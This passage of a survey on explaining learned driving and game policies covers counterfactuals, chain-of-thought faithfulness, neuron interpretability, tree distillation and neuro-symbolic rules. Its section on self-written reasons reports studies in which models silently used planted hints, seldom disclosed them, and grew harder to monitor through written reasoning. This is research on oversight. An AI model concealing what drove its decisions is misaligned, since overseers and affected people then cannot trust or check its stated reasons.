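The fast method sometimes produced states that could not exist, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. The other three search states the simulator can reach, so they avoid this problem but need a simulator and much more time. Only the fast method could answer the passenger behind the truck within the required two seconds, and its answer might describe an impossible scene. An accident investigator could easily wait three minutes for one of the others.

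The number of changes is a bigger obstacle than the time. Even the best method changed 31% of the features on average, or about 12 out of 38. An explanation such as "the car would have waited if these twelve things had been different" leaves the listener to guess which of them mattered. Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any change of action, so a state where the policy moved six bikes instead of seven could count. That doesn't help someone who asks why the policy didn't take a specific alternative action. They ran no user study, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

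For the car, the last two methods would give quite different answers. Looking back, the software might find that the car would have passed sooner if it had stopped further behind the truck, with a view round it. Looking forward, it might find that the car will pass if it first edges to the left. A passenger can use the second answer, while the first is more useful to an engineer.

### Reasons that a model writes for itself

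Language models, and now some driving models, can write reasons for their own decisions. These reasons resemble MYCIN's answers to WHY, but MYCIN took its answers from a record of the rules it had tried. A language model generates its reason with the same network that made the decision, and nothing guarantees that the reason describes how the network computed that decision.

Researchers test such reasons by changing the input. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In the car, the hint might be the line "most vehicles overtake here" in the navigation data. If the car overtakes with that line and waits without it, but the only reason it gives is that the road was clear, the explanation leaves out the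 line that changed the decision.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

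Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning mentioned them in 69.7% of those, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. The higher rates may not reflect progress, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in this test and 39% in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Classifying the same cases a different way also raised the overall rate to 82.6%. Customers therefore learn very little from a single faithfulness percentage that a company quotes for its model.

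How often an influence appears in the reasoning also depends on what kind it is. A supposedly stolen answer key was mentioned 79.4% of the time, but a claim about the model's own earlier answer was mentioned only 35.5% of the time.

The most worrying result for an affected person is that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though some of the gap may just reflect brevity, because the prompt asked for a choice, not an explanation. Either way, anyone who receives only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it, so the log should include the reasoning.

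Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, added information that a model's output had described as missing. In one case, a small model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving the year of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not have this effect.

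Over many cases, only one of three designs showed the missing fact moving the choice significantly more than an irrelevant sentence did. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect on the option the model had named than on one it had not mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. Checking a reason against the input takes little effort and would catch these errors.

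Other evidence favours stated reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the hint results, because an explanation can list criteria that a model does use and still omit the one improper influence that decided a particular case, which a person disputing the decision most needs to know. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that fine-tuned models struggled to put into words even factors they had correctly identified as influential.

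Larger models may not solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at proposing a change to the input that would reverse their own decision, but Young found almost no relation between a model's size and its faithfulness.

More capable models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude that OpenAI's researchers will find it harder to monitor models through their written reasoning as the models grow more intelligent. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

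### Reading the network from inside

If a model's explanations of its own decisions are unreliable, researchers can examine its neurons, though for years most expected little from this. The usual difficulty was that a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, so they were studying an approximation of the network.

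That view faced strong challenges in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described about as compactly with ordinary neurons as with the separated concepts. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

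The essay also covers image models, which are closer to the models that process a car's camera images. In the network with the cat-and-car neuron, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, they could interpret 99–100% of them.

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November by a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

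So the claim that single neurons are hopelessly mixed looks wrong, at least for recent language models. But even if every neuron had a clear label, the full account of one decision would be far too long to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That still left 320 active neurons per layer for each token (a word or part of one). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest model in the Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

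Shone and Dunlap had the same difficulty with facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although these neurons mostly represented related concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Lindsey describes investigations at Anthropic into what a model was "thinking" when it did something unwanted, which is nearer to explaining a single decision. The people doing this work have full access to the model and plenty of time.

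### What the oncoming driver would need

If the manufacturer wanted to use the network's neurons to tell the driver who had to brake why the car pulled out from behind the truck, its engineers would first need descriptions of those neurons that hold for that scene and that version of the software. With Tigges and colleagues' descriptions, a second model can predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire in a given text, but the comparison was with random text, and telling a clear lane from one that only looks clear is a much finer distinction.

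The engineers would also have to show that the neurons they cite caused the car to pass. They could switch those neurons off in the saved network and see whether the car waits. To rule out other causes, they could replace the activity of the rest of the network with its activity in other scenes and see whether the car still passes. If the few neurons they cite fail either test, the short explanation is incomplete, even if its labels sound sensible.

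Finally, someone would have to summarize hundreds of neurons in one or two statements that the driver can dispute, such as "the car registered an empty lane for the two seconds before it moved". The driver could check that statement against a dashcam recording, which isn't possible with a list of neurons.

Until engineers can do all this, the manufacturer can rerun the saved network with the driver's car visible a second earlier, or with the truck stationary for half as long, and report what the network does each time.

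## Replacing a learned policy with a readable one

If a readable policy drove the car instead of a network, the manufacturer would not have to reconstruct why the network made a decision. Engineers can train such a policy from scratch or train it to imitate the network. Either way, they need to measure how much performance they lose.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, not black boxes with explanations added afterwards. If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must differ from it somewhere and will be wrong there.

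Rudin also calls it a "myth" that a readable model must be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of late payments, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because researchers could find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

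The theory behind this claim concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models under consideration, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the data allow many different models to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best model's error, at least one of them is probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a simpler class of models contains one about as accurate as $f^*$. The proof doesn't identify that model, and finding it can take a great deal of computation.

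*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data tend to put a larger share of the possible models in the Rashomon set, the group of models whose accuracy is close to the best. This helps explain why simple models often do well in lending, healthcare and criminal justice, where chance affects many outcomes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb for checking a particular dataset. If several very different algorithms perform alike on it, a simple model of similar accuracy may well exist.

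The argument is weaker for images. A short rule about individual pixels would be useless, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision. Rudin instead suggests a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, for example a bird's head with the head of a known sparrow. A person can see which parts matched, but the network still learned what counts as similar.

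The argument is also weaker for long sequences of decisions. Each action changes the situations that follow, so a model can predict the next action almost perfectly and still drive badly.

### What readability costs on tables of data

Since Rudin wrote, foundation models have become the strongest competitors on tabular data. These networks are trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. They take labelled examples from a new table as part of their input and make predictions without further training.

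*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The readable models on the leaderboard include the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that an EBM adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a person can plot and check every contribution.

| Model | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
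|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, a sum of many decision trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo ratings reflect how often one competitor beats another. On the usual scale, these ratings imply that LightGBM beats the EBM on about 71% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular beats the EBM on about 98%.

A foundation model's advantage can be tiny, however. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for an EBM and 0.8440 for a foundation model. The EBM processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically 2–4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees such as LightGBM.

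Rudin's claim therefore holds for some tabular datasets, but the benchmark no longer supports it as a general expectation. Rudin also proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. That proposal still makes sense because the accuracy lost by using a readable method varies so much between datasets.

The truck example from the previous section shows one way an additive model can lose accuracy. The network's score for passing started at 0.2. The truck's stillness alone added 0.3 and a clear lane alone added 0.2, but together they raised the score to 0.9. Adding the two effects separately gives only 0.7. To capture the remaining 0.2, the model needs an extra term for that pair, and it becomes harder to read as such terms accumulate.

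### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that uses a trained network to teach one:

1. Run the network and collect the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
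3. Give each state a weight equal to the gap between its best and worst Q-values, the same measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips.
4. Draw training examples in proportion to these weights and fit a tree to them.
5. Run the tree, have the network label the states it reaches, add them to the data, and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

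The repetition is necessary because an imperfect tree gets into situations the network would have avoided, and the tree needs examples of how to recover from them.

The truck scene therefore has a weight of 0.7 when the chance of a collision is 0.002, as it did for HIGHLIGHTS. If the chance is 0.01, passing scores −11 and waiting scores −10, so the weight is 1. The riskier scene counts about 1.4 times as much when the algorithm fits the tree.

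Both weights are small beside the 999 for a child running into the road, a scene that counts as much as about 1,400 ordinary truck scenes. This priority is sensible, but a tree with room for only a few tests may never learn when to pass a truck. As with HIGHLIGHTS, a danger that the network underestimates will get too little weight.

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a similar algorithm that gives every state the same weight. For the video game Pong, they recorded the smallest tree that reached a given score, counting both tests and final actions as nodes:

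| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The network scored 21, one point more than the 127-node tree. The tree needed another 642 nodes to match it. On cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, three nodes were enough for a perfect score. A controller for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189.

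### Training the readable policy directly

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOT* that a small tree trained to imitate a network may use its few tests to copy details of the network's behaviour that hardly affect the reward. For instance, a driving network might leave a slightly different gap behind each type of vehicle, and a tree that copied those gaps could run out of tests before it checked the oncoming lane. VIPER's weights reduce this problem, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees still don't give the best performance for their size.

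SPOT searches for the tree with the highest reward and needs no teacher. It calculates the value of each state under the current tree, finds the best tree given those values, and repeats. The method requires an explicit MDP with a list of states. An earlier exact method could handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states. SPOT scales further, but six features with ten possible values each already produce a million states.

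Reinforcement learning can also train a tree without listing the states. But training works by small adjustments, and a small adjustment to a yes-or-no test usually changes nothing. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) solves this by using strict tests when the tree acts and treating them as gradual when calculating the adjustments. A neural network estimates how good each state is during training, but only the tree chooses actions. The resulting trees averaged about 50 nodes and performed comparably to neural networks in most of the environments tested.

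A readable policy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for programs that behaved similarly. The programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to unfamiliar environments. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports editable, tree-shaped programs that matched their networks. However, each test in these trees can combine several features, which makes it harder to follow.

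Recent scores show how much the cost depends on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves (final actions) to imitate existing networks. These are six of their ten comparisons:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 |
| Mountain car | −102 | −101 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 233 | 149 |
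| Half-cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The tree probably beat the network on lunar lander because the network was poor. On half-cheetah, the tree reached only 56% of its teacher's score, compared with 96% for VIPER's tree in 2018. The newer tree still had the higher absolute score, and its percentage was lower because its teacher was much better. A percentage of the network's score can therefore be misleading unless the network is about as good as networks get on that task.

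In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 small policies from larger networks and found that no type was best on every task. The best compromise between reward and readability was a tree on Pong and a small network on lunar lander. None of their policies solved Seaquest, a video game whose state consists of 180 numbers.

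### Trees for policies with memory

An ordinary decision tree chooses an action from the present situation alone, so it can't express "wait one step, then pass" if the road looks the same at both moments, even though that was the best plan when the truck might have been either parked or queuing.

*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) starts from controllers with a few memory modes. Each mode has one table for choosing actions and another for switching modes, and the method converts both tables into decision trees. The car would need two modes. It waits in the first, and if the truck is still there, it switches to the second and passes.

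The rewriting is exact, so the controller loses no performance. But the method rewrites controllers made by planning tools, so it does not turn a driving network into a tree. A person may also need to interpret the result. In one case the rules moved an agent south, then east, north and west, and a person had to work out that it was going in circles.

### Making the comparison fair

To find out what readability costs, engineers should decide in advance how much performance they are willing to lose. They then train networks and readable policies of several sizes and look for the smallest readable policy within that limit. The result is only as good as the comparison:

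- Both policies should have the same inputs. VIPER's Pong tree received the position and speed of the ball, while its teacher worked from images. If a car's tree needs a camera network to report "truck, stationary", the errors of that network belong in the tree's score.
- Both should get equal tuning effort. Rudin objects to comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gave its directly trained trees and its networks 60 tuning trials each.
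- The tests should be closed-loop, meaning that each policy has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem in which one policy agrees with the best policy in all but one of the states it visits and earns nothing. Another disagrees in all but one and earns nearly the maximum.
- Engineers should plot performance against size over the whole range. When Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree for a version of lunar lander, its average score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then recovered to 206 with 32. Anyone who had stopped at 116 would have concluded that small trees fail. The scores also varied widely between runs, so each point on the plot needs many of them.
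- Unusual cases need their own results. If a hidden oncoming car appears in one scene in a thousand, a tree that gets every such scene wrong can still match the network 99.9% of the time.

### When a tree is too large to read

A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them. Answering the passenger's question requires only the path for that decision, which software can shorten to a sentence. An auditor who wants to know every circumstance in which the car passes may have to read the whole tree, and would probably find a small neural network no harder to understand.

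Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of readability separately. They rewrite every policy as step-by-step code, then record how long it takes to choose one action and how much space the code occupies. Trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network's code could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure involves a human reader, and Ringer and Tokic, who measure readability by counting leaves, say that user studies are still necessary.

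Even a short path can mislead. A tree-fitting algorithm picks tests for how well they separate the training examples, so a path may include conditions that have little to do with the decision, like the age limit in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism. The thresholds also come without justification. If a tree requires 143 metres of clear view, that number came from the training data, and someone still has to determine whether it is safe.

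### Driving with the tree or only explaining with it

If the decision tree drives the car, the path through it shows exactly how it chose each action. If the network keeps driving and engineers use the tree only to explain it, the tree is a surrogate, and its explanations of the network can be wrong. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree and the network choose the same action. Rudin argues that a surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a wrong explanation one time in ten, which makes all its explanations untrustworthy.

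Engineers can run both the tree and the network on the recorded scene to check whether their actions differ. But the two models can choose the same action for different reasons. Suppose most parked trucks in the training data had their hazard lights on. The tree might test for the lights while the network responds to how long the truck has been still. Their actions would match until the car encountered a parked truck with its lights off, but every explanation that mentioned the lights would have been false even before then.

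Bastani and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but a program that checks all possible situations showed that the tree could miss a ball starting near the edge of the screen. The network it imitated did not have this fault, so anyone using the tree as a surrogate would have wrongly blamed the network for it.

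When used as the policy itself, the tree was easy to repair. The researchers added one test at the top and ran the checking program again, which proved that the new tree never loses. They could not tell whether the network had other faults.

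## Combining learned models with symbolic rules

The Pong decision tree received the ball's position as a number, but a car has to extract such information from camera images. A readable driving policy therefore still needs a neural network to interpret the images, which makes the car neuro-symbolic. Where its engineers put the boundary between the network and the rules determines what they can explain.

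| Design | In the truck example | What the trace explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perception feeding rules | A network reports "parked" and "lane clear", and a rule decides | How those facts led to the decision | Why the network reported them |
| Rules choosing among learned skills | A rule selects "pass", and a network steers | Which manoeuvre the car is attempting, and why | How it steers |
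| Rules checking a learned proposal | A network proposes passing, and a rule can forbid it | Every refusal | Why the network made the proposal |
| Rules and network blended | Both score each action, and the car combines the scores | The rules' share of the score | The network's share |
| Rules used only in training | Rules push the network toward certain actions while it learns | Nothing about a particular decision | The whole decision |

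### A rule that needs two facts

Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.8 that the truck is parked and 0.9 that the oncoming lane is clear. The rule for passing requires both conditions. If the two are independent, the rule's score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the car passes only when the score is 0.75 or above, it waits.

The log shows exactly how the rule was applied. It contains both probabilities, the score and the limit, so an engineer can calculate that the car would have passed if the probability of "parked" had been at least 0.84. But the log doesn't show why the network produced the 0.8, and finding out requires the same post-hoc methods as for any other network.

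The assumption of independence may not hold, because both probabilities come from the same camera and dirt on the lens could make both wrong at once. Without the assumption, the probability that both facts hold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, and the car might have met its own standard for passing.

Multiplication also lets confidence about the truck make up for doubt about the lane. If the probabilities are 0.99 for "parked" and 0.77 for "lane clear", the score is 0.76, and the car pulls out despite a 23% chance that the lane is not clear. The rule needs a separate minimum for the "lane clear" probability. An auditor can spot this flaw by reading the rule, but would find it much harder to spot in a network.

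### When "parked" does not mean parked

Engineers could teach the network these concepts by labelling thousands of images as "parked" or "not parked". Because labels are expensive, they often train it only on the final decision, for example on recordings of drivers who passed or waited. Training then adjusts the network until the rule produces the recorded decisions. The network may produce the right decisions even though its concepts don't mean what the engineers intended. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut.

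In a small example, a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. The training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both totals right, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Its trace shows correct addition of misread digits.

The truck rule allows even more shortcuts. There are four possible situations, depending on whether the truck is parked and whether the lane is clear, and the car should wait in three of them. When one of those three occurs, the network can report any of the three without changing the decision. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right. Only one of them also identifies every situation correctly, so the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, $M$ situations that lead to the same decision multiply the number of possibilities by $M^M$.

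Suppose the network has learned one of these shortcuts. When the truck is parked and the lane is not clear, it reports that the truck is not parked and the lane is clear. The car correctly waits, but the passenger hears that it is waiting for the truck to move, when the real obstacle is oncoming traffic. Checking the car's decisions won't reveal the fault, because they are all correct.

Now the manufacturer puts the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that lets the ambulance pass any stationary truck if the lane is clear. The ambulance pulls out into traffic. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar failure in which a network confuses pedestrians with red lights. The confusion is harmless while both mean "stop", but an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency would also drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

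Formal proofs have the same weakness. A program may prove that the car never passes unless the network outputs "lane clear", but the proof gives little assurance if that output doesn't mean the lane is actually clear.

Nobody knows how common shortcuts are in deployed systems, although researchers have found them in many neuro-symbolic benchmarks. Whether they are possible depends on four things:

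- **The rule.** If every situation led to a different decision, a network with the wrong concepts would make visible mistakes.
- **The training data.** Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the digit example removes every shortcut. The first sum forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other digits follow.
- **The training objective.** The network above reads both 2 and 5 as 4. If training also required it to redraw the digits from its own readings, it would fail, because it couldn't know which of the two to draw.
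- **What the network is able to learn.** If one network sees only the truck and another sees only the lane, none of the 26 shortcuts is possible, provided the training data cover all four situations. If the recordings never show an unparked truck beside a clear lane, the first network can report "parked" for every truck and the car will still match every recorded decision.

Engineers can investigate reasoning shortcuts before they train a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether a set of rules allows exactly one assignment of meanings. The tool countrss counts the shortcuts in a given task.

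A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything useful. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) warns that this can happen when rules provide most of the training signal. For example, a network that never reports a clear lane would never break the rule "pass only if the lane is clear".

### Labels, extra tasks and honest doubt

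Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, and it may not take many labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) provides a network with prototypes of each concept and reports that the network learns much better concepts from very few labels, including on real driving images.

Training the same network on several tasks can also reduce the number of shortcuts. Suppose the network must also learn when to mark a truck as an obstruction on the fleet's map, which depends only on whether the truck is parked. The network can then no longer confuse parked trucks with unparked ones. It can still misreport the lane when the truck is not parked, which leaves 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 shortcuts instead of 26. A third task that depended only on the lane would remove those too.

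When neither remedy is available, the network's probabilities should at least reflect the uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that when several meanings fit the data equally well, a model should give them equal probability. Whenever the car waits, the network would then assign each of the three explanations a probability of one third. The passenger would hear that the truck isn't parked or the lane isn't clear, and that the car's system can't determine which. This explanation is true, though not very helpful, and it shows engineers which concepts need labels.

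Many systems can't express this doubt because they treat concepts as independent. If "parked" and "lane clear" each had an independent probability of one third, the system would assign a one-in-nine chance to both being true, in which case the car should pass, although the correct action in the training data is to wait. Training therefore pushes the network towards one meaning, with no evidence that it is the right one.

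### Rules that forbid and rules that fade

Rules can also check what a network proposes, as in the drug-manufacturing system that Rombach and colleagues designed. Researchers call this shielding when the rules block actions outright. A rule that blocks a pass because the clear view is only 140 metres fully explains that decision, but the log of an allowed pass shows only that no rule forbade it. The auditor can use that log to answer the questions about procedure but not the one about judgment. A shield also doesn't help a passenger whose car waits indefinitely behind a parked truck, because waiting breaks no safety rule.

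In other systems the rules affect only training. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) uses rules learned from easy versions of a task to train a network on harder ones. In one of its two methods, an action that the rules recommend gets up to double weight. If a car's network gave passing a probability of 0.2 and the rules recommended it, doubling its weight would raise the probability to about 0.33. The extra weight shrinks to zero during training so that imperfect rules do no lasting harm. Of the methods tested, only this one came close to the best possible score on the hardest version of a game about keys and doors.

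The finished policy is a neural network, so engineers can't explain its decisions by quoting the rules. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar method that also adjusts Q-values, and say it improves interpretability. It may make the training process easier to interpret, but it is hard to see how it helps explain a decision made after the rules' influence has faded.

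### Blending two policies

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023) introduced NUDGE, which uses a trained network to find weighted rules and then selects every action using those rules. The rules can use only concepts that people have defined, so NUDGE cannot reproduce what the network does if the task requires a concept that is missing.

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, keep the network and run it alongside the rules:

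$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s)$$

Here $\beta$ is the network's weight, which changes with the situation. In the video game Kangaroo, where a kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue its child, readable rules set $\beta$. They give more weight to the network when a monkey or a falling coconut is close, and to the logic policy when nothing is nearby.

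These are scores on three games, where 100 is human performance and 0 is random play. DQN and PPO are two standard ways to train a network.

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98 | 26 | 112 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 61 | 15 | −4 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 4 | 28 | 2 | 48 |

Blending clearly helped performance, but it weakens the explanation. Suppose the rules give passing the truck a probability of 0.1, the network gives it 0.7, and $\beta$ is 0.8. The blended probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, of which the network contributes 0.56 and the rules 0.02. A passenger who heard only the rules would learn almost nothing about why the car passed.

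BlendRL can also show which pixels influenced the network, with the usual limits of feature attribution. The larger problem is that in the game Kangaroo, BlendRL relies on the network when danger is close. A car built the same way would rely most on its network in the seconds before a collision, which are the seconds an investigator most needs to understand.

### Learning what "left of" means

BlendRL's rules use concepts such as "left of" and "close by", which people had to define separately for each game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if it also means on the same platform, whereas in the underwater game Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth.

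Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, have the agent learn these definitions. A language model first writes a general definition of each concept. A small network then learns its own version, with one penalty for departing from the general definition and another for playing badly. The researchers trained the logic policy in this way on versions of the games without enemies, three times for each game:

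| Definitions of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by the language model Claude and left unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from play alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude's definitions | 3,625 | 981 |

GRAIL nearly matched the experts, and its agents did better as their concepts moved away from the language model's definitions. However, this shift means that a reader who takes the rules literally can misunderstand them. In a skiing game, for example, "left of the flag" came to mean to the left and slightly ahead of it, because the skier has to steer before reaching the flag.

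Some concepts were wrong. In certain runs, "left of the ladder" also responded to a ladder on another platform, and "on the ladder" was more active on the top platform, probably because reaching it earned so much reward. The agents still scored reasonably well. To find such errors, Shindo and colleagues mapped where on the screen each concept was active. Engineers could check "parked" in a similar way by listing the trucks the network applies it to.

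In the full games, high-scoring agents did not always achieve the game's goal. GRAIL had the highest score in Kangaroo, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with expert definitions. In Seaquest, BlendRL scored highest but never completed a rescue, while GRAIL averaged about one.

### Rules that choose among learned skills

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, offer the most direct comparison of neural, symbolic and mixed decision-making within one system. Their system, NEXUS, has a separate network for each skill, and each network learns from its own readable reward function. A chooser selects a skill at every step. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, fights sharks and must surface for oxygen, the symbolic chooser has four rules:

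1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The neural chooser is a network that learns a Q-value for each skill. The mixed chooser uses rules to decide which skills are allowed, then picks the allowed skill with the highest learned Q-value.

Emunds and colleagues measured readability by counting the checks needed per decision. NEXUS's symbolic chooser needs three on average, while NUDGE, which has 16 rules for the same game, needs 23.56. This comparison overstates NEXUS's advantage because NUDGE's rules cover details such as aiming and firing, whereas NEXUS's rules stop at "fight" and leave the rest to a network. The count also assumes that every path through the rules is equally common.

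The researchers trained each version of NEXUS six times on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They then tested the Seaquest and Kangaroo agents on easier, enemy-free versions of those games that the agents had never seen. PQN is an ordinary network without separate skills.

| System | Seaquest score | Seaquest score, no enemies | Kangaroo level completed | Kangaroo level completed, no enemies |
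|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural chooser | 2,101 | 0 | 71% | 59% |
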